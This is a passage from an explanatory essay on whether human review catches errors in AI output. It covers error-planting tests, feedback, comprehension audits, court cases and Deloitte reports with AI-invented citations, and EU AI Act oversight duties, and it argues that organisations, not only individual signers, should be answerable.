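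The method works only if employees can't tell the planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the model's answers or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Old mistakes are more realistic, but an office with a very good model may not have many. The office must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that employees miss before paying the claims.

**Rotation and breaks.** The laboratory results suggest changing tasks at least every half hour, though the best interval will depend on the work. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a study of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found that performance declined more slowly, over the working day. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations and 39.9% of later ones, while the rate without AI stayed at about 40%. The AI's benefit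 had apparently disappeared by the fourth patient, perhaps because doctors tired of its alerts. This supports giving AI-assisted work to fresh reviewers, but the researchers didn't test a different schedule.

**Periods of unaided work** give people practice and show the office whether they can still do the job. Finished work can't show this, since two programmers with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted output, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out. The colonoscopy studies don't establish how much unaided work is enough, or whether it prevents a decline. The office would need about 385 errors in each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught, so it would probably have to pool several employees' results or use claims with known mistakes.

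**Feedback on outcomes.** Employees can hardly learn when to trust the model if nobody tells them which decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in a paper first released in December 2025. Only ten had any condition in which people learned the right answer after each case. The table shows how the pairs did compared with the better of the person and the AI alone, in Hedges' g:

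| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Comparisons with AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

An explanation may be useful only to people who can find out how often such explanations are wrong. But the estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so it doesn't establish complementarity. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Practice alone is no substitute for feedback, since it made the fullest display harmful in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

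An office can give reviewers feedback only on claims where it knows the right answer. It tends to hear about claims it wrongly refused, because employees complain, but not about claims it wrongly paid. Reviewers who learn only from complaints may become too lenient. The office should therefore check a random sample of approved claims, and give reviewers the results while they still remember the cases. Regular results would also help staff notice if the model gets worse, which few participants in the heart-sound trial reported unprompted.

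*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether people understand the work they have approved. The audits are for companies that develop AI, where models now write most of the code. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of up to about ninety minutes, those people explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail, without using AI to generate their answers. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they show that they understand it.

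The rarer failures are, the more audits it takes to find one. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend also auditing projects that show signs of trouble, such as very little human review.

Nobody has yet shown that these audits improve the work. They could take a lot of expert time, and people may learn to prepare for the questions instead of reading more carefully. A small office could try a simpler version by picking one approved report a week and asking the employee who signed it to explain the decision without the model's help. An employee could pass and still have missed a forged receipt, so the office would need to keep measuring what share of errors employees catch.

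## Making someone answerable for the check

Offices often respond to a missed error by making someone responsible for catching the next one. Suppose an office requires an employee to sign a "checked by" line on every expense decision. If a decision turns out to be wrong, an auditor knows whom to ask, and knowing this may make the employee read more carefully. But a signature doesn't give the employee the other things they need to catch errors. They need enough time for each claim, enough knowledge of the rules to recognise a bad decision, and the right information, including the receipts and the fact that a model proposed the answer. They also need the power to hold a payment that the finance director wants made by Friday.

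### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers were answerable for their court filings long before language models existed. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a proper basis.

The leading case on invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision in an injury claim against an airline. One of the claimant's lawyers had limited access to a database of federal cases, so he did his research with ChatGPT. The brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. A second lawyer signed it. His signature was supposed to be the check, but he read the brief for style and looked up none of the cases. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the pair submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined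 the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

The lawyers who wrote the brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* didn't know that AI had produced research they used. According to the special master's order in the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer at another firm used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to them. They copied its research into the brief without asking whether AI had produced it. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations, perhaps because each firm could assume that the other had. Legal Newsline reports that the special master called it a "collective debacle" and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

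Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute, with little time to check it, and still took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers on the case had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

Even a person who knows the risks may not check. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 people. When he learned that quotations in his filing were invented, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

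Most penalties are small. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 587 US entries involving lawyers in a public database in October 2026. Of these, 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. The amounts include legal fees as well as fines. Some penalties are much heavier. A New York judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

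Several courts have said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. That gives lawyers a good reason to admit a mistake, but only after the check has failed.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Newsday (2025) credits Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, with drawing attention to the errors.

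Deloitte explained in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025) that staff had used generative AI near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The staff had received training on the importance of checking all AI output against the sources. They had reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

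Six weeks later, Deloitte's Australian chief executive wrote in an apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts are compatible if somebody read the citations without looking up the works. Neither letter says who did the review or how much time they had. Formatting citations sounds like clerical work, which may have made a careful check seem unnecessary, and an invented book can look normal in a reference list.

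The client was also poorly placed to catch the errors. It had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about other uses. In letters published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), an official complained that even after the errors came to light, Deloitte's staff hadn't told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000.

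Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings. The department published a corrected version in October 2025, then corrected it again in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

A year after the refund, Western Australia's government asked for its money back on another Deloitte report, which had cost A$166,000. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes invented references and wrong totals, including two costs that add up to A$659 million but were totalled as A$399 million. This time Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI in the report, but it still failed to check the references or checked them badly. Critics spotted the invented ones, starting with a post on Reddit. The report's title includes the year 2025, so Deloitte may have written it before changing anything in response to the first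 case.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Vaquill analysed *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026.

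An invented citation that nobody notices never enters the database. The same is true of one that a careful lawyer removes before filing. The number of entries therefore depends on three things:

Recorded failures = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that reach the record

In a hypothetical example, lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year. Of these, 2% contain a fake citation, and courts mention 10% of the fakes in writing, which makes 20 recorded cases. The next year, lawyers file 40,000 briefs, 1% contain a fake, and courts mention 15% of the fakes, which makes 60 recorded cases. The number of recorded cases triples even though each brief is half as likely to contain a fake.

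A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better models and tools, which is plausible, but he also adds decisions to the count late. The total grew by 150 between Vaquill's count in October and Robert's in November, and only 117 cases date from October or later, so at least 33 of the added cases were from before October. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise.

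The database also can't show which groups make mistakes most often. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of its entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures aren't error rates, because nobody knows how many filings each group produced with AI.

Checking everything in a defined collection avoids the problem. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yian Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Because the audit didn't depend on complaints, it could also show that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fakes. No comparable audit exists for court filings or consultants' reports. The cases above show how a responsible person's check can fail, but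 not how often.

### What the rules ask of a reviewer

In 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. It is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most US states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand an AI tool's limits well enough to use it competently and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI use, which puts some of the responsibility on the people who decide how much time others have for checking.

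The opinion allows a lawyer to check less after testing a tool. For example, a lawyer who uses a model to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all after comparing a smaller set with the model's summaries and finding the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to compare. Even if 30 summaries are all accurate, the error rate could still be about 10% by the rule of three.

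A list of what to confirm gives a reviewer more guidance than a general duty of care. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule requiring verification that the legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites research in which AI tools made for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, so buying a specialist product doesn't remove the need to check.

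The European Union's AI Act regulates the system as well as the reviewer. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Approving expense claims probably isn't one of them. The people who oversee such a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

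| Requirement | Example: a model that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | The recruiter knows that it often misreads foreign qualifications |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a ranking without reading the applications |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 80 means |
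| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview someone whom the model ranked last |
| Intervene or stop the system | The recruiter can halt automatic rejection emails |

Article 26 adds that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover knowledge, information and power fairly well. They cover time less clearly, since it would have to count as "support", and neither article sets a minimum.

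The requirement about automation bias is probably the weakest, because knowing about a bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In the trial Sánchez described, planted errors misled physicians despite their AI-literacy training. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to catch any particular share of errors. Its most concrete check applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

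None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He first objects that the evidence doesn't show that people can do what these policies expect.

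His second objection follows from the first. The law may let a government agency use an algorithm that is too unreliable to decide alone, as long as an official reviews each decision. The agency can then adopt the algorithm and point to the official as the safeguard. If the official catches few errors, the public gets a flawed system that it would otherwise have rejected, along with a false sense of security. The agency and the supplier can also blame the official when something goes wrong.

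The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A control panel light had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

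Making someone answerable for the check fits some of the recorded failures better than others. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases, so blaming them seems fair. The Delaware lawyer who got the brief at the last minute had much less control. Someone who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions, in a system whose design wears down their attention, may have even less.

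Blame can also fall on a junior employee who had nothing to do with the error. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed a legal intern for invented citations. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

By December 2025, the partner responsible for Deloitte's welfare report was leaving the firm, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The head of the employment department believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. Australian senator Barbara Pocock objected that "removing one bad apple" wouldn't change the firm's culture. The partner may well have deserved the blame, but a new partner with the same deadlines and review process could easily miss the same kind of error.

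### Making the organisation answerable too

Green proposes requiring evidence before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show that the proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both arguments to public review. The office could do the same by planting errors and measuring how many the employee catches before it treats a signature as a safeguard. Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions is a partial example, since the company must show results before physicians check less. A test can still overstate how well reviewers catch errors if they are fresher or more attentive than they will be later, so the office would need to repeat it under normal conditions.

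Another answer is to give duties to the organisations that control the conditions of the check. A reviewer can't change a confusing display, hire a colleague or extend a deadline, but the developer or the employer can. The AI Act follows this approach, with separate duties for providers and deployers. Oberon Review reports that Australia's government plans contract clauses under which consultants remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. Such a clause makes errors more expensive for the firm, which can pay for more checking time, and makes it harder for the firm to blame the tool, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work.

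Green's objection still applies if an organisation can meet its duties on paper. A company could train its recruiters, install a stop button and record their names without ever finding out whether they catch bad rankings. Regulators would therefore need to ask how often recruiters catch bad rankings, as well as what their duties are.

Monitoring also works better when organisations share what they find. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake on one expense claim in 1,000. An office with 100 claims a month will have one such mistake about every ten months, and its employee may miss it. Fifty such offices will have about five a month between them. If their employees catch a quarter of these, they will find about 15 a year, which may be enough to reveal a pattern that no single office could see. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and tell the provider about serious incidents,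 which the provider must report to the authorities.

Shared monitoring depends on people reporting mistakes that they may have approved themselves. If the office disciplines whoever's name is on a faulty decision, employees will have a reason to keep quiet. The office could instead follow the example of some courts, which treat a prompt admission as a reason for leniency, and discipline only people who hide an error or who had the means to check and didn't.
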